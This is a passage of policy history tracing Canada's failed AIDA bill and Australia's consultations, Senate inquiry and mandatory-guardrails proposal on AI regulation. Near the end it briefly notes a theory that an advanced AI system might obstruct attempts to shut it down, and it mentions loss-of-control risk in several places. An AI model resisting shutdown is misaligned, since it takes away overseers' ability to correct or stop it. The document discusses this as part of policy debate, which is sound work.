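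Bengio wanted AIDA to require, from the day it passed, that companies register systems above a certain level of capability and report on their safety and security. A regulator would use the reports to write conditions for future permits, and developers would have to demonstrate safety even before they finished training a system. Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked if this was like approving a drug. Bengio agreed, and said that governments treat bridges and trains similarly. He was asking for a licensing system, which neither version of the bill contained. He also wanted the high-impact list to include threats to national security and to society.

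Perkins asked Bengio whether the duties for general-purpose systems went too far. Bengio said no, because these systems could be the most dangerous if misused. He added that stricter rules for them would push developers towards specialised systems, which contain less knowledge and can do less damage.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, wanted parliament to pass AIDA as soon as possible and wanted the act to cover the "potentially catastrophic" risks of large models. She proposed a confidential government registry where developers would describe the size, capabilities and training data of their largest models. But she thought Champagne had made the bill less flexible by moving requirements out of regulations and into the act. Tessari L'Allié had praised the same amendments for their flexibility. Both had a point, because cabinet could easily have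 changed the list of high-impact uses but would have had less freedom to change the duties.

Other people wanted AIDA passed for reasons unrelated to superhuman AI. Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that collecting, labelling and preparing data makes up 80% of the work in AI, and that the bill ignored it. He cited a magazine report about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who did such work for as little as one cent a task. Shee wanted companies to disclose how they gather and label their data and what they do to keep child and forced labour out of that work, much as a recent Canadian law on modern slavery requires for other supply chains. He argued that this would cost companies little because they already write detailed instructions for data labellers.

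### Take AIDA out and start again

Shee testified on 7 December 2023 alongside two of AIDA's toughest critics (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 102*, 2023). Bianca Wylie, a partner at the technology governance firm Digital Public, asked the committee to strike AIDA from the bill. She said she was there to hold MPs accountable for the false sense that something is better than nothing.

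Wylie argued that the same kind of software does different things in a hospital, a restaurant and a bus depot, and that the people who work in each place are the ones who understand the risks. She therefore wanted the ministers already in charge of areas such as cars and forestry to deal with AI in their own fields, and she did not want an AI commissioner. She said that few people have the time or energy to take a complaint to the Privacy Commissioner, and that a second office of the same kind would leave them no better off.

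This works well for software in a clinic or a car. It's much less clear who would be responsible for a newly trained general-purpose model that nobody has used yet. Wylie would probably not have seen that as a gap, because she regarded AI as "advanced computational statistics" and doubted that anyone could regulate it in general. Bengio thought the model itself could be dangerous, and better drafting of AIDA would not have settled that disagreement.

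Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, wanted an AI law, but one that several departments would write together, outside ISED. She wanted it to cover government as well as business, protect whistle-blowers and give workers a say. She also objected to the lack of public consultation. Champagne had often cited some 300 consultations, but an MP at the hearing said they all came after the minister tabled the bill, and that the minister's own list showed 216 with big business and 28 with academics.

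Three organisations and six individuals developed the case for a restart in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (Balsillie, Clement and colleagues, 2024), which OpenMedia published on 1 March 2024. They called AIDA fundamentally broken and asked MPs to remove it from Bill C-27 and send it out for public consultation. Their most serious complaint was that the government hadn't meaningfully consulted First Nations or other Indigenous peoples on any part of the bill. They quoted the Assembly of First Nations, which had told INDU that there was "no Nation-to-Nation consultation", and which regards control over data about First Nations as essential to self-government. The federal government had promised to support Indigenous control of data in a June 2023 action plan on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, but neither the bill nor Champagne's amendments mentioned it.

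INDU couldn't fix this complaint with an amendment, as it could the others, because MPs can rewrite a definition of harm but can't negotiate with First Nations on the government's behalf. Anyone who took the complaint seriously had a reason to start again, however good the text became. One signatory, the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey, added his name only "reluctantly" because of it.

The same group nevertheless offered pages of amendments in case MPs went ahead with the bill. Under these, a parliamentary committee would review the act within a year of its coming into force and every three years after that, and the minister would have 90 days to respond with a plan to fix any deficiencies. The Commissioner would report to parliament instead of the minister and would take complaints from the public. Companies would have to assess every AI system's effects on human rights. The group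 also wanted to ban some uses, such as facial recognition in public places.

### What industry asked for

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent its comments on the same day. It accepted that there would be a law but wanted a much narrower one. It considered Champagne's list of high-impact systems broader than the EU's list of high-risk ones, and some of the Chamber's examples are convincing. The class covering any decision about providing a "service" could include home repairs and entertainment, and the one covering biometric data about a person's behaviour could include a smartwatch that tracks hand movements.

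Some of its remedies would have removed most of the protection along with the excess. It wanted to limit the services class to government services, which would have released private companies that decide who gets a service and at what price. It wanted the employment class to cover only decisions that no human reviews, and an employer could escape that by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. It also asked INDU to drop content moderation from the list. (Tessari L'Allié was lukewarm about that class too, and said it might go too far.)

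On general-purpose AI, the Chamber argued that a developer can't foresee what thousands of business customers will do with its model, so those customers should carry the duties. That's reasonable for a shop's customer service chatbot, but it makes little sense for a dangerous ability in the model itself, because the shop can't retrain the model. The Chamber did want Canada to lead the world in preventing one such danger, the use of powerful AI for cyber attacks, but it asked for government support for research, not for duties on developers.

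The Chamber also objected to the criminal offences, which it said no other country had proposed, and to a power that would let the government remotely access companies' computer systems, including those abroad. It warned that governments with poor human rights records might copy this power.

Of the witnesses who appeared in person, Todd Bailey made the industry case most plainly. He was general counsel of Scale AI, a Canadian body that backs industrial AI projects and is unconnected with the American company of that name. His full statement is in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He urged MPs not to legislate out of fear, arguing that existing laws already apply to AI and that vague rules would drive Canadian companies elsewhere. He also complained that AI businesses made up just 5% of the committee's witnesses. That figure is compatible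 with the 216 consultations with big business, because those were held by the minister, to whom business apparently had better access than to the committee.

In questions, Bailey raised two objections that safety advocates needed to answer. He said that if a law applies only to models above a certain size, companies will build just below the limit, and that smaller models can do harm too. This objection is stronger against Hadfield's registry of the largest models than against Bengio's, which depended on capability. Bailey also suspected that big technology companies were stoking fears about AI because strict rules would keep small competitors out. The Chamber's brief doesn't fit that theory very well, because the Chamber represents digital technology firms among others, and it asked INDU to cut back the general-purpose duties.

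Not all technology companies opposed the bill. Nicole Janssen of AltaML, whose name was on the April 2023 letter, told MPs that the bill was necessary and a solid step in the right direction. Amazon Web Services opened its remarks at a hearing on 7 February by reminding members that it might spend up to nearly C$25 billion on Canadian infrastructure by 2037 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2024).

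### What divided the witnesses, and what didn't

Perkins replied to Bengio, "I never like passing an imperfect bill", because parliament takes five to ten years to come back to a subject. If he was right, Canada would live with AIDA's mistakes for a long time. But the delay was also a reason not to vote the bill down, since a replacement could take just as long. Both camps had supported building reviews into the law to address this problem. Balsillie and colleagues had drafted a compulsory review every three years, and Tessari L'Allié agreed at once when Garon asked him about an automatic review, though he conceded that the government had once promised to update the federal privacy law in the same way and never did.

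Most of those who wanted a regulator wanted it to be independent of ISED or watched from outside the department. The Chamber wanted an independent Commissioner, as did Balsillie and colleagues and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who otherwise wanted the bill passed urgently. Tessari L'Allié thought that a regulator would need dozens or hundreds of staff and would probably have to sit inside ISED, but he wanted a parliamentary office to watch it. Hadfield was the main exception. She worried that an independent commission would look only at the harms of AI and give too little weight to its benefits, though she was open to an office under parliament.

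Nuclear power was a recurring precedent, used to support different arguments. Brandusescu said nuclear agencies showed why no single body should both promote and police an industry. AIGS Canada wanted an AI commission modelled on Canada's nuclear safety regulator. Bailey credited clear regulation for the CANDU reactor, a Canadian design sold around the world.

Witnesses disagreed about catastrophic risk. Bailey told MPs there was a consensus that any world-ending risk was perhaps 20 or 30 years away. Bengio's evidence a week later makes that consensus hard to believe in, and Perkins was understandably puzzled to hear Bailey and Tessari L'Allié side by side. The rights groups mostly wrote about discrimination, surveillance and consultation, and neither endorsed nor attacked the extinction warnings.

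Amending the bill to define harm more broadly than harm to individuals would have suited nearly everyone outside industry. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill, wanted the definition to include harm to groups and to democracy. Balsillie and colleagues also wanted it to cover groups, and Hadfield wanted the bill to address systemic harms such as financial instability and threats to national security. A broader definition wouldn't have created the permits Bengio wanted, but it would have given a regulator a legal reason to look at large-scale risks. AIGS Canada, the rights groups and the Canadian Red Cross also agreed in criticising the security exemptions. INDU never got far enough to debate either point.

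### Clause by clause

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began its clause-by-clause review on 8 April 2024 (*Evidence Number 116*, 2024). Members took the bill in order, so they had to get through the new privacy law and the privacy tribunal before they reached AIDA. The first Conservative amendment would have written a fundamental right to privacy into Part 1 (House of Commons record). On 29 May, members were still on clause 2 and a Conservative amendment numbered nine (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2024). The committee paused its study that day until September (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-27 Summary Timeline*).

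The committee got stuck on the tribunal, which the government wanted to keep and the opposition wanted to remove. The Liberals needed at least one opposition vote to win anything on the committee, so they had a motive to keep talking instead of voting. In a motion reprinted in Slaw's *Regulation on the Rocks*, Perkins accused them of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to block amendments that the Privacy Commissioner had recommended.

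Perkins moved his motion on 26 September 2024, at the last meeting INDU held on the bill. Champagne had just told the newspaper *La Presse* that the opposition parties had spent a year slowing the bill down. Ryan Turnbull, the Liberal who usually spoke for the government on the committee, denied that there had been a filibuster but acknowledged "an impasse on the tribunal". He proposed that the committee study something else while the parties negotiated in private. His attempt to end the debate failed by six votes to five. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Perkins eventually withdrew his motion, and the members agreed that the chair would write to Champagne and ask him to be more careful about what he told the press.

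Masse said at that meeting that the privacy work was still worth saving, but he also said, "I'm not sure whether we can legitimately get to the AI stuff". He doubted there would be enough time for AIDA even if the parliament ran its full term, given what the Senate was likely to do with the bill.

By then the House of Commons was barely passing any bills. The Conservatives were holding up most business in a dispute over documents that the House had ordered the government to produce for the police, according to National Magazine's *Death on the order paper*. On 21 November INDU confirmed that its study would stay paused until at least February 2025. Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024) noted that many amendments were still pending and that the parties disagreed about AIDA as well as the tribunal.

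The prorogation of parliament on 6 January 2025 ended Bill C-27. Blakes' *Digital Policy Issues Face Uncertain Future After Prorogation of Parliament* (2025) reported that the Governor General had accepted Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request to prorogue until 24 March.

### Why the bill died

The slow timetable explains most of the bill's failure. Bill C-27 was before Parliament for nearly 31 months, but INDU held no hearings on it for the first 15. The House didn't start the second-reading debate until November 2022, and MPs didn't send the bill to committee until April 2023. Once hearings began, witness testimony took almost five months, and the main stretch of clause-by-clause work lasted about seven weeks. The government controlled much of the early part of that timetable, so Champagne's complaint about the opposition applies only to the second half of the delay.

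INDU also had other business. The meeting at which Tessari L'Allié testified had officially begun 18 days earlier as a debate about mobile phone prices, and a Conservative MP moved another motion on that subject on the day of the testimony. Masse complained that Bill C-27 was "soaking everything up".

Combining privacy and AI in one bill made these problems worse for both. AI took up a large share of the witness hearings, which delayed a privacy law with fairly broad support. The privacy tribunal then delayed AIDA. Slaw's columnist, who liked AIDA's general approach, blamed both the combination and the unstable politics of late 2024, and both explanations fit the record.

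The split among AIDA's critics looks much less important. Even if every witness had agreed with Tessari L'Allié, INDU would still have started with clause 2 and been held up over the tribunal. If the critics had united behind a separate AI bill, only the government or a majority in the House could have given them one, and the public consultation that the rights groups wanted might well have run past January 2025.

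Their disagreement would probably have mattered a great deal if INDU had reached AIDA. One opposition MP said in December 2023 that members were still openly debating whether the AI part deserved to go forward, and thought the Liberals might pass it with help from the Bloc. Perkins was already citing the witnesses who wanted to start over. Senator Deacon told The Hill Times that the study had descended into "bickering and gamesmanship". He was sure the privacy reforms could have passed with more goodwill, but was not sure about AIDA, which he called the most challenging part.

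The failure to consult before June 2022 probably contributed to the Act's end, though less directly than critics claimed. If the government had consulted first, it might have tabled a bill closer to the November 2023 text. INDU could then have avoided the autumn's argument about missing wording and perhaps started voting a few months sooner. But it would still have had to deal with the tribunal first, and nothing suggests that the parties would have settled that dispute any faster.

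## Australia's first open letters and the Senate inquiry, 2023 to 2024

Australia's government consulted the public before it drafted an AI law, as AIDA's critics had wanted Ottawa to do. On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. According to the law firm Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023), the department asked 20 questions and wanted help finding gaps in how Australia governed AI. By the end of 2024 the government had received 510 submissions and promised binding rules for high-risk AI. A Senate committee had also recommended an AI act, but the government still hadn't introduced a bill.

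The pressure on the government to act came at least partly from officials. Capital Brief's *How ChatGPT set off alarm bells inside the Albanese government* (2023) describes February emails in which the department sent the industry minister, Ed Husic, a briefing on ChatGPT marked "Urgent". In a press release, *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023), the opposition Coalition of the Liberal and National parties welcomed the discussion paper and accepted that government would probably have a role in reducing the risks.

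### Two submissions on frontier models

The department suggested sorting AI systems into risk levels by likely impact, with a standard set of precautions for each level. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), a submission from the non-profit Gradient Institute, objected that this scheme missed frontier models altogether.

McCalman and colleagues distinguished the risks of using AI for a particular job from the risks of developing a powerful model. The first kind depends on the job. For example, a face recognition system may misidentify someone, but it can't give a patient a wrong explanation of a blood test. They thought existing laws and regulators could handle this first kind of risk, with some updating and advice from a new expert body.

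McCalman and colleagues argued that frontier models are different because developers improve them largely by adding computing power, and abilities then appear that nobody designed or predicted, some of them dangerous. They cited research suggesting that language models could already help people make chemical weapons and pandemic-class pathogens. Testers can't try every possible prompt, so they may miss a dangerous ability before release, and rules for hospitals or banks don't help with a danger that is already in the model. The group therefore wanted to require developers to show that a model poses no danger to public safety before releasing it, much as drug companies do. Since a pandemic or a cyber attack can cross borders, they also wanted Australia to push for international agreements.

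McCalman and colleagues' own premises make that test very hard to pass. If nobody can be sure that a model has no hidden abilities, no developer can prove that its model is safe. The group didn't want to ban all frontier models, so in practice a regulator would have to decide how much evidence short of proof to accept.

Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital rights group, thought there was "likely no need for technology-specific legislation". It wanted the government to enforce existing laws, strengthen the Privacy Act, let individuals sue, and build all of this on a federal human rights framework. Its best example was Robodebt, an automated government scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. EFA pointed out that Robodebt involved no AI, so a law that depended on a definition of AI would not have covered it.

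EFA wanted compulsory rules instead of voluntary principles. It also wanted the law to ban uses that posed an "unacceptable risk", a category the department had left out, and to require the government to compensate people harmed by its automated systems.

EFA and the Gradient Institute agreed that existing law should be the main way to regulate ordinary uses of AI. EFA's argument is strong for harms like Robodebt, where a court can order compensation afterwards, but much weaker for an engineered pandemic, where compensation would be of little use.

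Neither submission fits the general pattern well. According to the government's later summary, industry groups mostly preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. But *Stakeholders at odds over need for new AI laws* (Swan, 2023) reported divisions within business and the technology sector, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2023) found the same among AI companies.

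### The letter to Ed Husic

In the week the discussion paper came out, leading AI experts published a joint statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A television host read the statement to Husic on the day he launched the paper. Husic replied that people were worried about technology "getting ahead of itself" and gave Robodebt as his example, without mentioning extinction (Australian Government, *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*).

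Australians for AI Safety published its first open letter to him that July, a few days before submissions were due. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post for supporters on an effective altruism forum, the letter asked Husic to do four things:

- recognise that AI carries catastrophic and existential risks
- deal with uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside the better-known ones
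- work with other countries on international governance
- support research into AI safety

These requests were modest. The signatories didn't ask for a pause or a licensing system, and the group's spokesperson, Greg Sadler, said they wanted safety to be "part of the mix".

Australians for AI Safety described the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise. One was Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, who wanted regulation to require transparency from AI labs. He said it wasn't safe or ethical to keep releasing more advanced systems without the tools to analyse and monitor them. The signatories also included non-researchers such as Kyriacos, who builds startups and organises AI safety groups. He mentioned having signed when he wrote to a politician near his home in Sydney to ask for a meeting.

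Sadler said that Husic kept dismissing the possibility of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". Mulheron (2023) repeated the charge in a radio report that week. Sadler's press release quotes only those two words and doesn't say when or where Husic used them, so it's hard to tell whether he was rejecting the risk or complaining about the tone of the debate. The complaint about the discussion paper is easier to check. One supporter was disappointed that the government could publish 42 pages on AI "without mentioning the main thing people are talking about". McCalman and colleagues, who had read the paper closely, also found that it didn't acknowledge the new safety risks of frontier models.

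Good Ancestors, Sadler's charity, also ran workshops to help people write submissions. About 50 people had attended by the time of the forum post. Roughly three-quarters said they would probably make a submission, and about 70% said they probably wouldn't have done so without the workshop. On those figures, the workshops may have led to two or three dozen of the 510 submissions, which is a good result for a few evenings' work but too few to distort the consultation.

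In a comment under the post, an organiser called it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical voice in international negotiations on AI if things continued as they were. Less than four months later, Husic signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. Its signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Either the organiser had misjudged the government or the government had changed its position. The letter may have helped, but refusing would have been more unusual than signing, since Australia was one of 28 signatories.

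### Husic's position and the interim response

Husic described his views fairly consistently. At the summit, a journalist asked him and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, what risks AI posed to Australia. Marles raised existential risk first and said it was important to think about it early. Husic acknowledged that people in the consultation had asked what "handbrake" would stop AI if it worked against human interests, but he soon moved on to biased data, jobs and health insurance. The Australian Government's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023) records him saying, "I'm not worried about robots taking over", and adding that he was worried about disinformation doing so.

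He said nearly the same thing in January 2024, at the launch of the government's interim response to the consultation. He said in the Australian Government's *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* (2024) that "the days of self-regulation are gone". He argued that regulation and innovation can go together, as they do in medicines and air travel, and that low public trust was holding back the use of AI.

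Husic wanted binding rules, but mainly for harms that people could already see, which is a defensible priority for a minister. But his remark about robots doesn't address the safety advocates' concerns, because a terrorist could use a chatbot to help design a pathogen without any machine trying to take over.

The interim response went further than Husic's remarks. The government conceded that existing laws didn't do enough to address frontier models or high-risk uses, or to prevent harm. It also promised to act consistently with the Bletchley Declaration, including on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". That met the first request in the July letter, at least formally.

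The plan that followed was narrower. The government would consider mandatory guardrails for AI in "legitimate, but high-risk settings" and leave low-risk uses largely alone. Guardrails for settings such as hospitals would not help against someone using AI to plan an attack unless they also bound the company that built the model.

Husic set up a temporary expert group to define "high risk" and outline the guardrails. In the meantime, he asked the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the use of AI, to write a voluntary safety standard. When journalists asked whether Australia was falling behind countries such as Canada, he replied that the Canadians were still working through their own legislation. INDU was indeed in the middle of its hearings at the time. He wanted the work done in 2024 but wouldn't name a month for a bill.

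### The Seoul promise

The second international AI summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, the countries that joined the Seoul Declaration, including Australia, committed to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. A year later, in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), the group described the commitment as a promise by Husic.

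In the declaration, the participants expressed support for one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies, so calling it a promise is generous. A government could sign it without planning an institute of its own, and the text set no deadline or budget. The declaration was still useful to advocates. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all moved to set up institutes, and Australia had now endorsed the idea without saying what it would do at home. Advocates could ask Husic what Australia planned to do without first having to persuade anyone that AI might cause a catastrophe.

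### The Senate takes evidence

The Senate inquiry began on 26 March 2024, when the Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence after a motion by Tim Ayres of the governing Labor Party, David Shoebridge of the Greens and the independent David Pocock, according to SmartCompany. Another Labor senator, Tony Sheldon, chaired the committee, with Shoebridge as deputy. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists the full membership. Ayres became industry minister in May 2025.

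The committee examined the uptake of AI, including issues from copyright to data centres' water use. Safety advocates used the part of its terms of reference that mentioned risks and harms. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) summarises the charity's submission, which covered both misuse of AI and loss of control. Most of the submission was about an Australian AI safety institute that would evaluate advanced systems, promote frontier safety research and work with its counterparts abroad. The charity also suggested changing import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA. This would make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen, and it wouldn't need any AI company to cooperate.

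In the joint submission from Australians for AI Safety, more than 40 experts also asked for an institute. They argued that people too often learn lessons only after something goes wrong, and that the world can't risk this with systems that "approach or surpass human-level capabilities". Others outside Sadler's two groups made similar requests to the inquiry for a body to oversee AI, including the IT company Infosys and a university research centre on automated decision-making.

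Sadler testified on 16 August 2024. He told the senators that the National AI Centre was doing good work, but that its job of getting businesses to adopt AI competed with safety. He wanted a separate institute, on the British model, dedicated to studying the risks of next-generation models. Soroush Pour, who runs the AI testing company Harmony Intelligence, warned that those models could pose grave risks to public safety, and said an institute would help create an export industry. His company works with governments and AI labs on such tests, so it might well have gained from an institute. Lee Hickin of Microsoft also supported Australia joining the network of institutes.

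Microsoft's support makes sense, because an institute that tests models and shares research costs a large company little and may spare it from dealing with different tests in each country. After hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me".

### What the senators recommended

The committee's 222-page final report reached the Senate on 27 November 2024. It made 13 recommendations (Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024)), none of which was for a safety institute.

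The first three recommendations were nonetheless stronger than anything in the July 2023 letter. They appear in the report's second chapter, the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*. The committee wanted a dedicated AI act for the whole economy, the most ambitious of three options in the government's September proposals paper. The act would define high-risk AI by general principles, with a non-exhaustive list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models such as large language models.

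The Human Rights Law Centre had told the committee it wanted an AI act similar to the EU's. The Financial Services Council and DIGI, a digital industry group, wanted the government to look first at what existing law could do. The senators decided against only adapting existing laws, because amending many statutes separately would leave gaps and require constant updates as AI changed. They also wanted Australia to keep in step with other countries, including Canada, whose AI bill, AIDA, died less than six weeks after the committee reported.

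The committee's reasons for treating general-purpose models as high-risk had little to do with catastrophe. Its report has a short passage on frontier models, which draws on Good Ancestors' submission, and the committee accepted that such models might help someone design chemical weapons. But it justified the third recommendation by citing the companies' secrecy, market power, use of copyrighted work and personal data, and "disappointing avoidance" of its questions.

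The senators had spent a lot of time on those questions. They asked Google which of 28 listed products had supplied user data for AI training, and Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data. Meta said it didn't use data from children's accounts, but wouldn't say whether it used photos of children that their parents had posted. Amazon, Google and Meta probably did more than any safety advocate to bring about the third recommendation.

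Like AIDA's amended text, the recommendation also had the weakness of not distinguishing the strongest models from weaker ones. The committee argued that companies able to build general-purpose models can afford to comply with the rules, which is true of Google but not necessarily of a university team with a small language model. McCalman and colleagues had been more careful. They thought that an early version of GPT-4 almost certainly counted as a frontier model and that GPT-3 almost certainly didn't.

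### The dissent and the additional comments

In their *Dissenting report*, the Coalition's two members, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, called an AI act a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to other laws couldn't. They argued that an act would inevitably hurt Australia's productivity, which was barely growing. They also thought that a good set of principles would make a list of high-risk uses redundant, including its entry for general-purpose models.

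In the same document, McGrath and Reynolds called the government's "complete inaction" on AI a disgrace. That was an exaggeration, because the government had, among other things, amended the criminal code in August 2024 to cover sexual deepfakes. But they had a point about preventing harm in general, since ten months after admitting that existing laws didn't do this adequately, the government had produced only a voluntary standard and another consultation. The two senators took AI's threats to cyber security and national security seriously, so safety advocates couldn't dismiss the Coalition, even though it wanted narrower laws than they did.

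Shoebridge, for the Australian Greens, supported several of the report's recommendations but thought it focused too much on high-risk AI and neglected everyday uses. He asked for a national AI strategy and a plan for the environmental impact of data centres.

Pocock's views were the closest to those of the safety advocates. In his *Additional comments* on the committee's interim report, which dealt mostly with elections, he had written that AI posed significant risks to "human civilisation as we know it". In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), on the final report, he backed all of the chair's recommendations and wanted some of them to go "further, faster". He asked for a guardrails law in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next budget, quoting Sadler's testimony in support of the centre. The advocates' main request therefore appeared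 in the published report, but as one independent senator's recommendation.

### The government's response

The government took 16 months to reply, tabling its response on 1 April 2026. The Australian Government (2026) grouped the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each one, and covered the first three in a general account of AI safety and regulation. It said "established laws" would remain the foundation of its approach, which was much closer to what McGrath and Reynolds had wanted than to the act the committee's Labor chair had recommended. The government was also setting up an AI Safety Institute, which would test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators but would "not be a regulator".

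Hunter Jay, a software engineer who runs the Sydney AI Safety Space, made a short submission to the inquiry in early 2024. *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* contains the letter he later sent in reply to the government. He welcomed the institute, which he had asked for, but thought it too small and too slow to arrive. His main complaint was that the government had ignored the two most important kinds of risk.

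One risk was misuse. Jay wrote that AI was making it easier to create infectious diseases or attack critical infrastructure, and that AI-assisted cyber attacks were already happening. He credited Anthropic with releasing its tools to cyber defenders first, but called it a failure of governments that public safety depended on a company's voluntary caution. The other risk was loss of control, which he thought possible within two to five years. He found nothing in the response about how to align AI systems with human values, or about pausing development if nobody could.

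He was right that the government didn't discuss loss of control, but he overstated his case on misuse. He wrote that, as far as he knew, the government hadn't addressed biological risks from AI. The response does mention a group of agencies, coordinated by Home Affairs, working on AI and synthetic biology, though it gives no details and the group may be doing little.

His complaint about speed is harder to dismiss, because the government reassured readers about jobs by citing an official study that relied on the capabilities of GPT-4, a model released before the 2023 discussion paper. Jay also acknowledged that the government was replying to a report about adopting AI. The committee's 13 recommendations hardly mentioned catastrophic risk, so the government could answer them all without giving its view on the dangers that worried him most.

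## The mandatory guardrails proposal and the submissions on it, September 2024

On 5 September 2024, while the Senate committee was still at work, Ed Husic and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) released the government's proposals paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. It proposed ten legal duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI and set out three options for putting them into law. The senators endorsed the third option, an AI act, in November, but the government dropped the plan in 2025.

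A temporary expert group that Husic had set up earlier in the year advised officials. Its members included Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute, according to the institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*. The institute had warned in 2023 that rules for particular uses of AI would miss frontier models, and officials now partly accepted this. They wrote of AI's "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation", and pointed out that governments already take precautions against uncertain dangers in medicines, chemicals and food. They also discussed loss of control, but thought its likelihood and severity were unclear because few people had researched it.

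The main legal argument for new rules was that some duties had to apply before an AI product went on sale. Many existing Australian laws apply to businesses that use AI, not to those that develop it, and take effect only after something has gone wrong. Officials argued that AI can spread harm across the economy too fast to rely on such laws alone.

### Which AI would count as high-risk

The guardrails would cover two kinds of AI. One was any system with a high-risk use. Organisations would assess this themselves by weighing six principles together:

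- (a) the risk to a person's human rights
- (b) the risk to a person's safety, or to their physical or mental health
- (c) the risk that a person suffers legal harm, defamation or something equally serious
- (d) the risk to groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) the risk to the Australian economy, society, environment and rule of law
- (f) how severe and widespread those harms would be

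For example, software that scans CVs and decides whether someone suits a job would be high-risk because it could discriminate and keep people out of work, while software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably wouldn't be. Principles (d) and (e) were broader than the definition of harm in Canada's AIDA, which covered only harm to individuals. Defence and national security would get separate treatment.

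Organisations that would have to apply the principles found them vague. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, complained in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) that it couldn't tell whether one principle was enough to make a use high-risk or several had to apply. The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* lists ways to rate harms, such as whether they are reversible and how many people they affect. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested that companies should be able to ask a regulator to review their own assessments. One of them, Edward Santow, had also sat on the expert group.

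The other kind was general-purpose AI, which the department defined by adapting AIDA's amended text. It reasoned that nobody can foresee everything such a model might do, and that by the time a danger is foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. It therefore proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models.

Elsewhere in the paper, though, officials described this category as only "advanced, highly-capable" models, which is a much smaller group. They also asked whether to identify the risky ones by computing power, a scientific panel or some other test. The glossary defined FLOPS as a measure of a computer's speed, but the thresholds that officials mentioned refer to the total number of calculations used to train a model. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendations, but it too asked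 for clarification of the paper's explanation of general-purpose AI.

### The ten guardrails

The duties would fall on developers, who design, build, train or adapt AI, and on deployers, who use or supply an AI system to provide a product or service.

1. Accountability: publish who is responsible for what, how the organisation plans to comply, and what training its staff receive.
2. Risk management: identify risks to people, groups and society before anyone uses the system, reduce them, and keep looking for new ones.
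3. Data: obtain training data legally, disclose its sources, check it for quality and bias, and protect it from attackers.
4. Testing: measure performance before release and monitor the system afterwards. Developers of general-purpose models must also do adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous abilities.
5. Human oversight: make sure that qualified people can understand the system, intervene, and reverse its decisions if necessary.
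6. Informing users: tell people when AI helps to make a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI, and make best efforts to ensure that AI-generated content is detectable.
7. Complaints: give people a way to challenge decisions that harm them.
8. Sharing information: developers tell deployers about a system's abilities, limits and risks, and deployers report serious failures back to developers.
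9. Records: keep technical documents that authorities can inspect. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous abilities must also disclose the training run to the Australian government.
10. Conformity assessment: check the system against the other guardrails before release, obtain a certificate, and repeat the check periodically and after major changes. The developer, a third party or a regulator could do it.

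Most of the proposed guardrails are procedures. They would require a company to look for risks and record what it found, but would not specify how safe a product has to be. This is understandable in rules meant to cover both CV scanners and chatbots, and it would have left a lot to technical standards and to whoever did the conformity assessments.

Some respondents noticed that the list had little on when to switch a system off. CHOICE, a consumer group, asked in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) for explicit guidelines on when companies should suspend or terminate a system instead of always trying to mitigate its risks. Farthing and colleagues wanted every organisation to have a plan for retiring its AI safely. They also saw merit in a "kill switch", an emergency procedure for a system that is causing, or is likely to cause, extreme harm at scale. Husic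 had talked about a kill switch after the paper came out. Farthing and colleagues noted that some theorists think an advanced system might obstruct attempts to shut it down, in which case a written procedure wouldn't be enough.

### Three ways to put the duties into law

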